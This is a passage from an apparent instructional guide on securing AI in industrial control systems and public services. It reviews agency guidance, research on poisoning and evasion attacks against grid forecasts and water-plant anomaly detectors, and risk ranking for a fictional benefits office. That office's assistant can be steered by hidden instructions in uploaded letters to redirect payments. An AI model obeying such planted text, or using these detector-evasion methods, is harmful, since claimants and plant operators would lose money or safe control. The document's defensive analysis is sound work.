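In a control room, availability also means that operators can monitor and control the process. Attackers who got into Polish energy sites through internet-facing devices destroyed data on operators' control screens and corrupted the firmware of other equipment. According to *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*, the renewable energy systems kept generating power, but the grid operator could no longer monitor or control them as intended.

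Industrial control systems have much stricter timing requirements than office systems. *Baiting AI* (Pasikhani, Gope et al., 2026) reports that field devices often respond in under a millisecond and that controllers typically update every 1 to 50 milliseconds. If a security program delayed a message by 100 milliseconds, an office worker would not notice, but a controller with a 10-millisecond cycle would run ten cycles without the message. Querying a model in the cloud usually takes even longer, so AI that takes part in fast control has to run on or near the controller.

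Control equipment can stay in service for decades, often longer than its supplier supports it. *IT-Bedrohungslage in Bezug auf industrielle Steuerungssysteme und kritische Infrastrukturen 2024* (Arians, Gatz et al., 2025), a German report on threats to nuclear plants and other infrastructure, lists missing updates for old systems among the factors that enlarge the attack surface. It also notes that programmable controls have replaced many hard-wired ones in nuclear plants. Nobody can reprogram a hard-wired relay over a network. Many old controllers accept commands from any machine that can reach them, so their operators rely on keeping unauthorized users and devices off the network, and each new connection made for AI weakens that protection.

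### The Purdue model

Engineers describe control networks with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels by its distance from the physical process. Traffic should normally pass only between neighbouring levels. Operators usually put a buffer network between level 3 and the business network so that machines on the two sides don't connect directly.

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* uses the model to classify AI. Nine security agencies from seven countries published the document on 3 December 2025. The uses in this table are examples from it, and the last column gives the connections that each use tends to create.

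| Level | Equipment | AI use | New connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | Supplying data to train models | Readings travel up to wherever training takes place |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help maintain a safe state | New model versions travel down to the controller |
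| 2: local supervision | Control software and operators' screens | Spotting early signs of equipment trouble | Process data goes to a model, and alerts go to operators |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians (databases of past readings), production systems | Predicting maintenance, advising operators | Years of pooled data go to a model, and recommendations come back |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and corporate systems | LLMs and agents that improve workflows, analysis of OT and IT data together | Control data leaves the plant network, perhaps for a cloud |

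Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and LLMs at levels 4 and 5. Data tends to flow up the levels, while models and advice tend to flow down. The downward flows need more protection because they can change what the equipment does. For example, an anomaly detector on a pump controller may be trained on a server at level 3 or in a supplier's cloud, using months of records, and someone then has to copy each new version to the controller. An attacker who tampers with the model before it is copied gets a malicious file to level 1 by the approved route.

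The agencies note that some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need the internet to work. Such a device could connect level 0 or 1 directly to a supplier, bypassing the levels above and the firewalls between the plant and the office.

### The nine agencies' principles

The guidance is voluntary and addresses the owners and operators of critical infrastructure. It has four principles:

1. **Understand AI.** Operators should learn how AI fails and who is responsible for it at each stage of its life. Staff should keep their manual skills and know how to check an AI output by other means, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own hearing.
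2. **Consider AI use in the OT domain.** Operators should first ask whether an established technology would do the job. If they still want AI, they should control where their data goes, find out what suppliers have built in, and check that the system meets the plant's timing requirements.
3. **Establish AI governance and assurance frameworks.** Management, engineers and security staff should divide up responsibilities and bring AI into existing audits. They should test a system on dedicated equipment, then on realistic hardware outside production, and only then in the plant.
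4. **Embed oversight and failsafe practices.** Operators should list every AI component and everything that depends on it, log inputs and outputs, define a known good state, and plan for the AI's failure.

The agencies also list ten risks and their effects on a plant.

| Risk | Effects |
|---|---|
| Manipulation of data, models or software | Lost availability, danger to people, financial loss, compromise that spreads through the network |
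| Poor data quality | Less safety and availability |
| Model drift, as conditions move away from the training data | Lost productivity, less safety and availability |
| Decisions that staff cannot explain | Slower recovery, harder troubleshooting, danger to people |
| False alarms that overload operators | Unnecessary downtime, human error, danger to people |
| Difficulty complying with regulation | Danger to people, financial and reputational loss |
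| Dependence on AI | Lost skills, harder troubleshooting |
| Poor fit with existing equipment | Higher maintenance costs, harder recovery |
| Added complexity | Danger to people, harder troubleshooting |
| Unreliable or invented outputs | Unsafe conditions, damaged equipment, halted production, cascading failure |

Only manipulation mainly concerns attacks, but an attacker could also cause several of the others. *FEVA-ICS*, a 2026 study of AI-based intrusion detectors by Ghosh, Meshram and colleagues, gives its hypothetical attacker two goals: to hide an attack, or to set off so many false alarms that operators stop responding. If an attacker poisons a model's data gradually, engineers may mistake the falling accuracy for ordinary drift and retrain the model on the same poisoned data.

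#### LLMs and safety decisions

CISA and its partners write that LLMs "almost certainly should not" make decisions about physical safety in OT environments, such as how to prevent an explosion or a chemical release. They argue that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and that it can invent plausible but false information. Prompt injection is another reason, since a maintenance note or an alarm message could carry an attacker's instructions to the model.

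The wording is weaker than a ban and does not rule out LLMs that give advice. An engineer who asks an assistant which valve to close still makes the decision, but a false answer could have the same result as letting the assistant decide. The judgement also refers to LLMs, not to predictive models, which the agencies say help maintain a safe state at level 1. A small classifier is easier to test than an LLM because it has fewer possible outputs. An operator would still want a conventional safety system that can override it.

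### Limiting what the AI can reach

The agencies' main architectural advice is to push data out of the control network. A machine inside the network sends out selected data and accepts no connections from outside. If an AI platform instead logs into the historian to fetch data, it needs a standing account and an open path into the plant, and anyone who takes over the platform gains both. For data going to business networks, the agencies recommend one-way transfers through a staging area that the operator audits.

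Having the plant push data out to the AI closes one path into the plant, but someone still has to receive the AI's recommendations. If an engineer acts on a false one, the attack reaches the plant without a network connection. A push design alone also cannot support AI that adjusts equipment, because the commands have to travel into the plant. The guidance therefore favours systems that only make recommendations.

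Where AI controls equipment, the agencies want operators to limit what it does without a human in the loop, and warn that problems can escalate before anyone notices. A person can approve a new maintenance date or a change to tomorrow's pumping schedule, but can't approve each decision of a controller that makes 20 per second. For AI that updates control logic, the agencies suggest safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, and changes of state that call for human intervention. For example, a waterworks could let a model vary the chlorine dose within a narrow range enforced by a conventional controller, and require an operator's approval for any dose outside it. An attacker who controlled the model could then do harm only within that range.

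#### Falling back to conventional control

Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation. Conventional automation follows fixed rules, such as starting a pump when the level in a tank falls below two metres. The agencies advise operators to set thresholds for the switch, such as a minimum level of AI performance.

An attacker may be able to avoid triggering a performance threshold that switches the plant from AI control to a fallback. If the AI's false outputs look plausible, measured performance doesn't drop and the switch never happens. An attacker who only wants disruption can degrade the AI to force the plant into the less efficient fallback mode. The fallback also needs trustworthy inputs, because a fixed rule that reads a falsified tank level will produce the wrong response, just as the model did.

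In a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security*, cites this figure from an industry coalition's report. The figure reflects respondents' own estimates and concerns manual operation in general, not the loss of AI. A plant that loses only its AI can run on conventional automation if it has kept the old system working and its staff still know how to use it.

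### The generator case

CISA and its partners illustrate their advice with a fictional operator that is considering AI to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The model needs past sensor readings and maintenance records, and must process large amounts of plant data almost in real time. To count as a success, it must cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and improve overall equipment effectiveness by 10%.

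There are three safety and security requirements. The operator must protect the pooled data in transit and in storage and log any access or change. Data collection must stay within 80% of network bandwidth. False alarms must be rare, and every alarm must come with enough context for staff to act on it.

The agencies did not turn the case into a map of attack paths, but its data flows are clear enough to do so.

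| Data flow | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|
| Sensors to historian | Hide a developing fault, or fake one so that staff shut down a healthy generator |
| Past readings and repair records to training | Teach the model that the signs of a particular fault are normal |
| Historian to the AI platform | Learn the generator's condition and operating pattern, or block the data so that no warnings come |
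| Data collection over the shared network | Crowd out alarms and control messages by making the collector send too much |
| Predictions to maintenance staff | Suppress a warning, or bring about an outage at a chosen time |
| Model updates and supplier access | Replace the model, or get into the control network |
| Logs to investigators | Remove the evidence |

The only risk listed in the case is replacing equipment too early. An attacker would probably prefer to cause a missed warning and then a breakdown, which could cost far more than an unnecessary replacement. The success measures would also not reveal a backdoor that made the model ignore one rare fault.

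The 80% bandwidth ceiling on data collection protects availability but may be too high. If data collection reached that ceiling on a 100-megabit connection, 20 megabits would remain for everything else, and a plant whose control traffic peaks at 30 megabits would lose messages. Network equipment should enforce the limit, because an attacker who has taken over the collection software could ignore a limit set in that software.

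The less often generators fail, the rarer false alarms must be. Suppose a generator fails once every five years, or 1,825 days, and the model makes a prediction each day. If it warns correctly on all 30 days before the failure and wrongly on 1% of the other 1,795 days, it gives 30 correct warnings and about 18 false ones. An attacker who raised the false alarm rate to 5% would increase the false warnings to about 90. Only a quarter of warnings would then be correct, and staff might well begin to ignore them.

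The 30-day horizon helps the defender because staff have time to inspect the generator before acting on a warning, and an attacker hiding a slow fault may have to falsify readings for weeks. In a separate example, the agencies recommend monitoring a maintenance model's predictions for statistical outliers. This would catch a sudden run of unusual forecasts, but not a suppressed warning, because the resulting forecast would look normal.

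### Experiments on grid and water models

#### Restoring power after a blackout

When a distribution company restores power in stages after a blackout, it has to estimate how much each area will draw once reconnected. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (Chao, Ma and Zhang, 2025) simulates an attack on a model that makes these estimates. The attacker can query the forecasting service and alter weather data in transit to it, but does not know the model's parameters. This evasion attack changes only the few weather entries that most influence the forecast.

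The test system was a modified version of the IEEE 123-bus feeder, a standard simulated network, which faults had split into four microgrids, each with its own generation. Altering four entries was enough to leave 81% of the load in one microgrid unrestored. A second microgrid failed after six changes, with 22% of its load unrestored, and a third failed after eight, with 1% unrestored. The fourth recovered fully.

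The worst failure occurred when the real load was 2,844 kilowatts, only 0.8% above the 2,822 kilowatts in the plan, and the generators that had to make up the shortfall could not respond fast enough. The same microgrid had handled an error of similar size at the first stage, when the limit on how fast generators could increase their output did not yet apply. Keeping more flexible generation in reserve would therefore reduce the damage even if the forecasting model remained just as vulnerable.

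The 81% figure refers to a plan that cannot work as written. Human operators would probably notice the shortfall and reconnect fewer customers at a time, so in practice restoration might be slower.

Other uses of forecasts tolerate more error. Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, simulated factories that shift production to hours when they expect electricity to be cheap. The attacker knew the full price model and altered its inputs. When the changes were small enough to be hard to spot, the factories kept about 90% of their financial advantage over running at a constant rate. The direction of the changes mattered as well as their size. Kortmann and Cramer measured financial effects rather than safety, and they think an attack designed around the production schedule would be a stricter test. Because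 forecast error alone is a poor guide to harm, a mapping team should ask what decision a forecast feeds into.

#### Detecting attacks on a water plant

*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo et al., 2026) tests data poisoning on 11 detectors trained to learn what normal operation looks like and flag anything else. The data come from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small working treatment plant built for research. The assumed attacker knows roughly how the detectors work and can slip records of past attacks into the supposedly normal training data, but cannot change the calibration or test data. Someone could also cause the same contamination by accident by mislabeling a period in the archive.

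Each detector received an F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught. A perfect score is 1. The added attack records amounted to between 1% and 10% of the clean training data.

| Detector | F1 with clean data | F1 after 1% random contamination | Largest loss in any test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network that reads sequences (LSTM-AE) | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
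| Local outlier factor | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Angle-based detector | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Support vector machine | 0.81 | Little changed | 0.07 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.81 | Little changed | 0.05 |
| Isolation forest | 0.73 | Little changed | 0.00 |

Operators need to consider more than a detector's score on clean data, because the best detector by that measure lost half its score at 1% contamination. The isolation forest was stable, but it missed 42% of attack records even with clean training data. Two older and simpler methods, principal component analysis and the support vector machine, offered the best compromise between detection and stability. Ozbek and colleagues did not tune every detector equally, so the ranking might change with other settings.

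### From test systems to working plants

SWaT has real pumps and sensors but produces only five gallons of treated water a minute, according to *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026), or about 27,000 litres a day. A city's waterworks has more equipment, more variation in demand and more staff who might notice something odd. The 123-bus feeder exists only as a model. The percentages from either test are therefore poor estimates of what would happen at a particular plant, although the weaknesses behind them could well exist there.

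Many experiments also assume that attackers fully know the detector and how it processes data. Ghosh and colleagues criticise this assumption because attackers rarely have such knowledge in practice. Attackers must also keep falsified readings physically consistent, both with each other and over time. If the readings show more water entering a tank, for example, the reported level has to rise too. Attacks can still succeed under these restrictions. Ghosh and colleagues designed one that meets them and uses only the detector's responses, and it worked better than attacks developed on a substitute model.

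In tests on industrial hardware, attacks evaded neural network detectors more often when the attacker had more information about them. Pasikhani and colleagues used a real Siemens controller running a liquid-mixing process, and trained an AI adversary to disrupt the process without alerting five detectors. The detectors' recall, the share of attacks they catch, fell by 17% to 28% when the adversary had no information about them, and by up to 99.95% when it had full information. The adversary started with access to the field network, and gaining that access is often the hardest part of a real attack.

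Some assumptions make the simulated attacks too weak. Ozbek and colleagues kept their calibration data clean, although a real archive might be corrupt throughout, and they did not search for the most damaging records to insert. An operator can settle some of these questions by repeating such tests on a copy of its own system, using its own data and the access that its attack surface map shows an attacker could have.

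### Attacks on live systems

As of December 2026, no attack on an AI model inside a live industrial control system appears to have been publicly documented. NCSC-IE's accounts of a poisoned grid forecast and falsified water readings are hypothetical, and the Polish attackers used conventional methods. The nearest real case is an attack that used AI. *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes an intrusion at a municipal water utility in which an AI identified, assessed and targeted control systems by itself. Dragos calls it the first documented AI-assisted attack on an OT environment. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reported on a wider wave of attacks on utilities in August.

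The lack of documented attacks is only weak evidence that AI in plants is safe. As with prompt injection, victims may miss attacks or not report them, or attackers may have easier ways in, which in plants include internet-exposed controllers and outdated software. As operators fix these weaknesses and give AI more control over equipment, attackers may have more reason to target the model.

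## Ranking the attack paths

A map of the benefits office's assistant may contain dozens of attack paths, and the office can't close all of them at once. To decide which to deal with first, it has to estimate the risk of each.

### Likelihood times impact

The usual calculation is:

**risk = likelihood × impact**

A path with a 20% chance each year of costing the office £50,000 has an expected loss of £10,000 a year. A path with a 1% chance each year of costing £2 million has an expected loss of £20,000 a year, so it ranks higher, although it has only about a 10% chance of happening within ten years.

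The calculation ranks a frequent small loss and a rare large one equally if their expected losses match. This works for an office that can repay stolen benefits from its budget, but less well for a waterworks, where the rare loss might be a contaminated water supply. Many teams therefore also score how easily they could reverse the harm.

People also mean different things by likelihood. The US Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defines it as the probability that "a given threat is capable of exploiting a given vulnerability". Read literally, this covers whether an attack could work but not whether anyone will try it. Almost every assistant built on an LLM would then get a high score for prompt injection, since a patient attacker can usually find a wording that works. It is more useful to estimate separately how often attackers will try and how often an attempt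 will succeed.

### Why likelihood is hard to estimate for AI

Insurers can estimate the likelihood of a house fire from records of many houses over many years, but there are few such records for attacks on AI. Suppose the benefits office has run its assistant for two years without a known attack. If successful attacks occur at random, at an average rate of r per year, the chance of seeing none in two years is e^(−2r). This chance falls below 5% only when r is above about 1.5, so two years without a known attack can't rule out a rate of one successful attack a year. If 50 similar offices each had the same record, the same calculation would put the upper limit on the rate of successful attacks at about 3% a year for each office, provided that they would all have noticed an attack.

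The calculation also assumes a steady rate, which attackers have no reason to maintain. CISA added one of the Langflow flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities five days after the flaw was published, so an estimate from the week before would have been badly out of date. The office's own decisions also affect the rate, because if it closes the first path on its list, some attackers will move to the second.

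Models change as well, so the success rate from a test applies only to the version tested.

The office can still rank the attack paths by estimating each one's expected loss as a range. If one path's expected loss is between £50,000 and £500,000 and another's is between £1,000 and £10,000, the first ranks higher. The office needs better data only where the ranges overlap.

### Methods of ranking

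#### Risk matrices

In a risk matrix, assessors grade likelihood and impact, often from 1 to 5, and multiply the grades or look up the result in a coloured grid. The method is quick and needs no data. However, the grades are ordinal, which means a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying them can rank risks in the wrong order.

Suppose likelihood grade 2 covers 1% to 10% and grade 3 covers 10% to 50%, while impact grade 3 covers losses from £100,000 to £1 million. A path with a 9% chance of losing £900,000 scores 2 × 3 = 6. A path with an 11% chance of losing £110,000 scores 3 × 3 = 9 and ranks higher, although its expected loss is only £12,100, compared with £81,000 for the first path. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in 2008 that matrices can do worse than chance when more likely events tend to be less severe, as is common. A matrix can separate serious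 paths from trivial ones, but small differences in its scores mean little.

#### Vulnerability scores

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a software flaw from 0 to 10 based on assessors' answers to fixed questions. These include whether the attacker needs an account, whether the victim has to do anything, and how badly an attack would harm confidentiality, integrity and availability. Anyone who disagrees with a score can see which answer to dispute.

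A published CVSS score measures severity rather than risk. EchoLeak scored 9.3 whether Copilot could read a ministry's Cabinet papers or only an office's canteen menus. Organisations can adjust a score to their own circumstances, but many use the published number. CVSS also rates one flaw at a time, so a minor flaw in a tool gets a low score even if an attacker could use that tool as the first step towards the payment system.

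Some of the CVSS questions fit AI poorly. In version 3.1, the complexity of an attack is either low or high. A hidden instruction that works one time in a hundred could be rated either way, although an attacker can easily repeat it. Assessors must also decide whether the harm spreads beyond the vulnerable component. If it does, a flaw that leaks confidential data over the network, without an account or a click, scores 8.6 instead of 7.5. An assistant that reads mail, files and chats has no obvious boundary, so assessors may reasonably disagree. Version 4.0 rates the harm to other systems separately, but the assessor still has to decide where the first system ends. CVSS was also designed to rate flaws in one product that a supplier can fix, and prompt injection is not that kind of flaw.

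OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System project aims to extend CVSS to AI. A 2025 draft averaged the CVSS score with a second score for ten features of agents, such as autonomy, memory and use of tools. It is sensible to consider these features, but averaging can make a flaw look less serious than it would under CVSS alone. For example, a flaw with a CVSS score of 9 in an agent with a feature score of 3 gets a 6. The equal weights are also a matter of judgement, since there are too few incidents to test them against.

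#### Attack graphs

An attack graph shows every position an attacker could reach in a system and the steps between them. Its main advantage is showing which steps several paths share, since one security control at a shared step may block them all. Analysts can also assign each step a probability and multiply these along a path to estimate how likely the whole attack is to succeed.

Errors in the estimated probabilities also multiply along a path. Four steps estimated at 50% each give about 6%, but if the true figure for each step is 70%, the result is 24%. Leaving a connection out of the graph, such as the forgotten complaint form at the benefits office, would have the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. Large systems also have too many paths for anyone to check by hand, and the graph needs redrawing whenever permissions change.

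#### CISA's rules for patching

CISA (2026) took another approach on 10 June. Its Binding Operational Directive 26-04 tells federal agencies which software flaws to fix first, based on four criteria: whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether attackers have already exploited the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. The directive shortens the window for urgent fixes to three days and lets agencies defer less important ones, according to HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive Improving How Federal Agencies Prioritize the Reduction*. Inside Privacy reports that CISA was responding partly to AI's effect on how many flaws are found and how quickly attackers exploit them.

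An internet-facing Langflow server with a flaw on CISA's list would get high priority. In certain cases, agencies must also check whether an attacker got in before the patch, because patching doesn't usually remove an intruder. The criteria are much easier to check than a probability, but they work only for catalogued flaws that have a fix, which excludes attacks such as an instruction hidden in a letter. The second criterion also gives a new kind of attack lower priority until there are known victims.

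### Five paths to a claimant's money

Suppose the benefits office upgrades its assistant. It still reads letters that claimants upload, but it can now also change the bank account that receives a claimant's payments. The office is fictional, and so are the figures that follow. Its team finds five attack paths:

1. A fraudster posing as a landlord sends claimants letters about their rent, expecting them to upload the letters as evidence. Hidden text tells the assistant to send future payments to the fraudster's account.
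2. A criminal steals a claimant's password, logs in and asks the assistant to change the account.
3. Someone with a stolen staff account puts a false notice in the retrieval store, and the assistant tells claimants to confirm their bank details on a fake website.
4. An intruder on the office's network exploits a flaw in the serving software, takes the assistant's key, redirects payments in bulk and copies case files.
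5. Someone uploads thousands of long documents until the assistant stops responding.

The team scores each path from 1 to 3 on three questions, where 3 is worst.

| Path | Access needed | Harm | Reversibility | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | 3: no account, only claimants' addresses | 3: many people lose payments | 2: the office can repay them at its own cost | 8 | 18 |
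| Stolen password | 2: a claimant's account | 2: one person loses payments | 2: the office can repay that person | 6 | 8 |
| False notice | 1: a staff account | 3: many people disclose bank details | 2: the office can remove the notice and warn people | 6 | 6 |
| Software flaw | 1: a foothold on the network | 3: many people lose payments and privacy | 3: nobody can recall copied files | 7 | 9 |
| Flooding | 2: a claimant's account | 1: delays | 1: the service recovers | 4 | 2 |

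Hidden instructions rank first and flooding ranks last whether the team adds the scores or multiplies them. The stolen password and the false notice tie under addition, but multiplication puts the password ahead. That difference comes only from the arithmetic, so the team should treat the two as equal and start with whichever is cheaper to fix. Sending a confirmation code to the claimant's phone, for example, would stop many attacks with stolen passwords.

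A single fact can affect the ranking more than the choice of scale. If the serving software turned out to be reachable from the internet, its access score would rise from 1 to 3, and its sum of 9 would put it at the top of the list. The team should therefore check facts like this before refining the scoring.

The first path also gets around a common form of least privilege, which limits the assistant to the claimant's permissions. The hidden text arrives through an honest claimant's login, and that claimant is allowed to change their own account. David C's rule would help if the office applied it to the letter's author, who has no permissions.

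### Repeated attempts

A hidden instruction that rarely works can still be dangerous, because the fraudster can send many letters. Let p be the chance that one hostile upload succeeds and n the number of uploads. Each upload fails with probability 1 − p, so all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and

**P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

Suppose p is 1% and claimants upload 200 of the letters. The office could leave the assistant as it is, have a person review every change of account, or take away the assistant's power to make changes. If the reviewer stops nine in ten fraudulent changes, p falls to 0.1%.

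| Arrangement | Chance per upload | Chance of at least one success in 200 | Average number of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant changes accounts by itself | 1% | about 87% | 2 |
| A person reviews each change | 0.1% | about 18% | 0.2 |
| The assistant has no write access | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Review greatly lowers the probability, but a fraudster who gets ten times as many letters uploaded raises it back to about 86%. Removing the assistant's write access closes the path however many letters arrive, though claimants would then have to change their accounts on a separate form, which is less convenient. The hidden text could still make the assistant display a false phone number for "confirming" bank details, so the team should map and score that as a new path.

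#### When attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that every upload has the same chance of success and that one result doesn't affect another. Letters from a single fraudster break the second assumption, because they carry the same text to the same model. Suppose there is a 1% chance that this wording works on the office's model, but that if it works once, it works every time. The chance of at least one success is then 1% instead of 87%, but if the attack succeeds, it diverts 200 accounts. The average number of successes is two in both cases.

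Less extreme cases fall in between. If p is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9% for the whole batch, it still averages 1%, but the chance of at least one success is about 58%. A team that looks only at that chance could therefore overlook how many people a success would affect.

The formula is too optimistic when attackers learn from their failures. The office's assistant runs on an open model, so the fraudster can download a copy and test different wordings on it. If one wording works half the time on the real assistant, sending two letters gives a 75% chance that at least one will succeed, and the office never sees the attempts that failed on the copy.

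The reviewer's mistakes may also follow a pattern. Perhaps the reviewer stops every change to an account in a different name, which catches nine in ten fraudulent changes in the office's past cases. A fraudster who opens accounts in claimants' names gets past the reviewer every time, and the probability returns to 87%. But once the reviewer spots one fraudulent change, staff can search for similar letters and block them, so the fraudster may never get 200 attempts.

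The formula works best as a warning that a low success rate gives little protection against an attack that is easy to repeat. To use it as a forecast, the office would need to measure p in tests of its own assistant and roughly estimate how much the attempts depend on each other.

### Ranking risks across the United States

The US government tried to assess AI risks across all its critical infrastructure. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, required the agencies responsible for each sector to assess the risks within 90 days and every year after. Nine agencies sent the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, 17 assessments covering the 16 official sectors, including energy, water and health care, plus elections.

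GAO checked the assessments against six activities that it had selected from federal guidance.

| Activity | Fully addressed | Partly addressed | Not addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documenting the method | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Identifying uses of AI | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Identifying potential risks | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| Evaluating the level of risk | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Identifying ways to reduce risk | 16 | 0 | 1 |
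| Matching these measures to risks | 0 | 7 | 10 |

Most assessments described threats, vulnerabilities and possible harm, but only one identified the likelihood of an attack. None measured both the magnitude of harm and its probability. The agencies had found more than 150 beneficial uses of AI, but DHS could not tell from the assessments which uses most needed protection. One assessment mentioned "multiple strategies" for keeping networks reliable without naming them. GAO did not name the sectors behind its findings because the assessments could contain sensitive information, so outsiders can't tell how the water and energy assessments compare.

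#### The reasons and the reply

The agencies said that 90 days was too short and that they had little data on how their sectors used AI. CISA officials added that historical data might remain scarce. Lack of contact with industry was probably not the cause, since 17 of the 18 industry councils that answered GAO's questions said the agencies had asked for their views.

The template DHS gave agencies in late 2023 was a more basic problem. Most agencies followed it, but it did not cover likelihood, level of risk or the link between risks and countermeasures, so even a fully completed template could not be used to rank the risks. CISA's revised template of August 2024 distinguished attacks on AI, attacks using AI and failures, and allowed for percentages or rankings, but GAO found that it still did not fully cover likelihood or level of risk.

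GAO checked whether each assessment contained certain elements, but not whether those elements were correct, so an agency that invented its probabilities could have passed. With so few incidents to learn from, agencies would be more honest to give a broad range of probabilities, with reasons, than a precise percentage. DHS could still use those ranges to separate the largest risks from the smallest.

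GAO recommended that DHS quickly update its guidance and template and share them with all nine agencies. DHS agreed and, in a letter of 2 December 2024 printed in the report, promised to issue guidance by 31 March 2025 that would include "consequence and likelihood scoring". The Department of Defense also agreed with the report, and the other seven agencies either had no comments or sent technical ones.

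#### What has happened since

DHS did not deliver the guidance. President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, days before the second round of assessments was due. On 18 March, 13 days before DHS's own deadline, he signed another order that led to a review of infrastructure policy. According to GAO, DHS says it cannot develop any sector risk assessments until this review is complete. As of July 2026, the recommendation was still open, with an estimated completion date of 31 March 2027, two years later than DHS had promised.

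Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 deals with AI and cyber security but does not revive the sector assessments. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the order's tasks, which include directives for federal systems, a clearinghouse for information on AI-related vulnerabilities, and more security tools for infrastructure operators. CISA's patching directive, issued eight days after the order, prioritizes software fixes for federal agencies but does not compare the risks of AI in a power station with those in a hospital.

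Operators in the United States may also get less help with their own rankings. CISA is ending six free cyber security assessments for critical infrastructure because of its workload, which could leave some operators without useful information about their weaknesses (Geller, 2026, *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*). In its new strategic plan, the agency promises data-driven guidance on dependence on suppliers but mentions AI only briefly (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*).

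## Turning threats into security controls

The benefits office ranked hidden instructions in uploaded letters as its top threat. A useful recommendation for addressing this threat specifies which part of the system to change, what change to make and what evidence would show that someone has made it. If the office only recommended "protect the assistant against prompt injection", nobody could tell whether staff had followed the recommendation.

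### From a threat to a requirement someone can check

For the hidden instructions, the team could work like this:

1. It describes the threat. A fraudster hides text in a letter, and the text tells the assistant to redirect a claimant's payments.
2. It finds the affected part. The text arrives through the user interface, but the money moves because the assistant's key lets it write to the case database.
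3. It chooses a control. The office issues a new key that lets the assistant read payment details but not change them.
4. It decides what would count as evidence. An administrator can show the key's permissions, and a tester who tries to change an account with the key should get an error.

The office can state the result as a requirement that the assistant's key shall not permit changes to payment accounts. Two assessors would probably agree on whether the office had met this requirement, but they might well disagree about one that calls for "appropriate" access, since almost any set of permissions could pass. The team should also record the residual risk, which is whatever the control leaves open. For example, hidden text could still make the assistant display a false phone number.

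Teams usually choose controls from a catalogue, such as NIST's SP 800-53, instead of inventing them. Each control in SP 800-53 has a code. AC-06 is least privilege, from the access control family, and SI-10 is input validation, from the system and information integrity family. A number in brackets marks an addition to a control, so SC-07(10) adds preventing data theft to SC-07, boundary protection. A companion document, SP 800-53B, sets three baselines, which list the controls a federal system needs if a breach would have a low, moderate or high impact.

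### SAFE-AI

In *SAFE-AI*, Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) linked ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks, to NIST's catalogue of controls. They did this because NIST had not yet adapted its controls to AI and assessors used to ordinary IT might overlook AI-specific threats.

Federal agencies already follow a seven-step process from NIST for managing security risks. SAFE-AI changes only the three steps of preparing, selecting controls and assessing them. It divides a system into four elements: the environment (network, computers and storage), the platform (operating system, application and AI software), the model, and the AI data used to train and tune the model. For each threat, one table lists the related ATLAS technique, the controls for each element and the residual risk. A second table lists interview questions for assessors, based on the controls.

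The four elements do not fit every system. The benefits office's retrieval store falls outside the definition of AI data because the model reads its documents but does not learn from them. SAFE-AI's copy of ATLAS also has no entry for RAG Poisoning, the technique behind the false notice in the office's third attack path. Some rows seem to come from work on tax forms, since one discusses Google's document-reading service and another mentions an "IRS gatekeeper". A team will therefore probably need to add its own rows.

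#### One threat all the way through

SAFE-AI has a row for indirect prompt injection, which it links to the ATLAS technique AML.T0051. The row assigns six controls, all of them to the platform. Kressel and colleagues leave the details to each organisation, but at the benefits office the controls might look like this:

| Control | What the office does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AC-06, least privilege | Gives the assistant a key that cannot change payment accounts | The key's permissions, and an error when a tester tries |
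| CM-05, access restrictions for change | Lets only two named developers edit the system prompt or add tools | The list of accounts with editing rights, and the record of changes |
| SI-10, information input validation | Strips invisible text from letters before the model reads them | A test letter with white text on a white background |
| SI-03, malicious code protection | Scans letters for injected instructions | The share of hostile test letters that the scanner catches |
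| SI-04, system monitoring | Raises an alert when the assistant attempts something its key forbids | An alert from a staged attempt |
| AU-06, audit record review | Has staff review the assistant's actions every week | Dated reviews, with a note of what staff did about each problem |

The first control is the only one that stops the assistant from redirecting a payment no matter what the letter contains. Input validation and scanning make a successful injection less likely, while monitoring and log reviews help staff notice one. The restrictions on changes prevent an attacker who has manipulated the model or stolen a staff account from altering the assistant's standing instructions.

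A code alone does not guarantee any of this. One of SAFE-AI's questions about least privilege is whether any roles have more access than they need. If the office has decided that the assistant should change claimants' bank accounts, it can truthfully answer no, because the task requires that access. The office would then pass the assessment with its worst attack path still open, so it first has to decide whether the assistant should change bank accounts at all.

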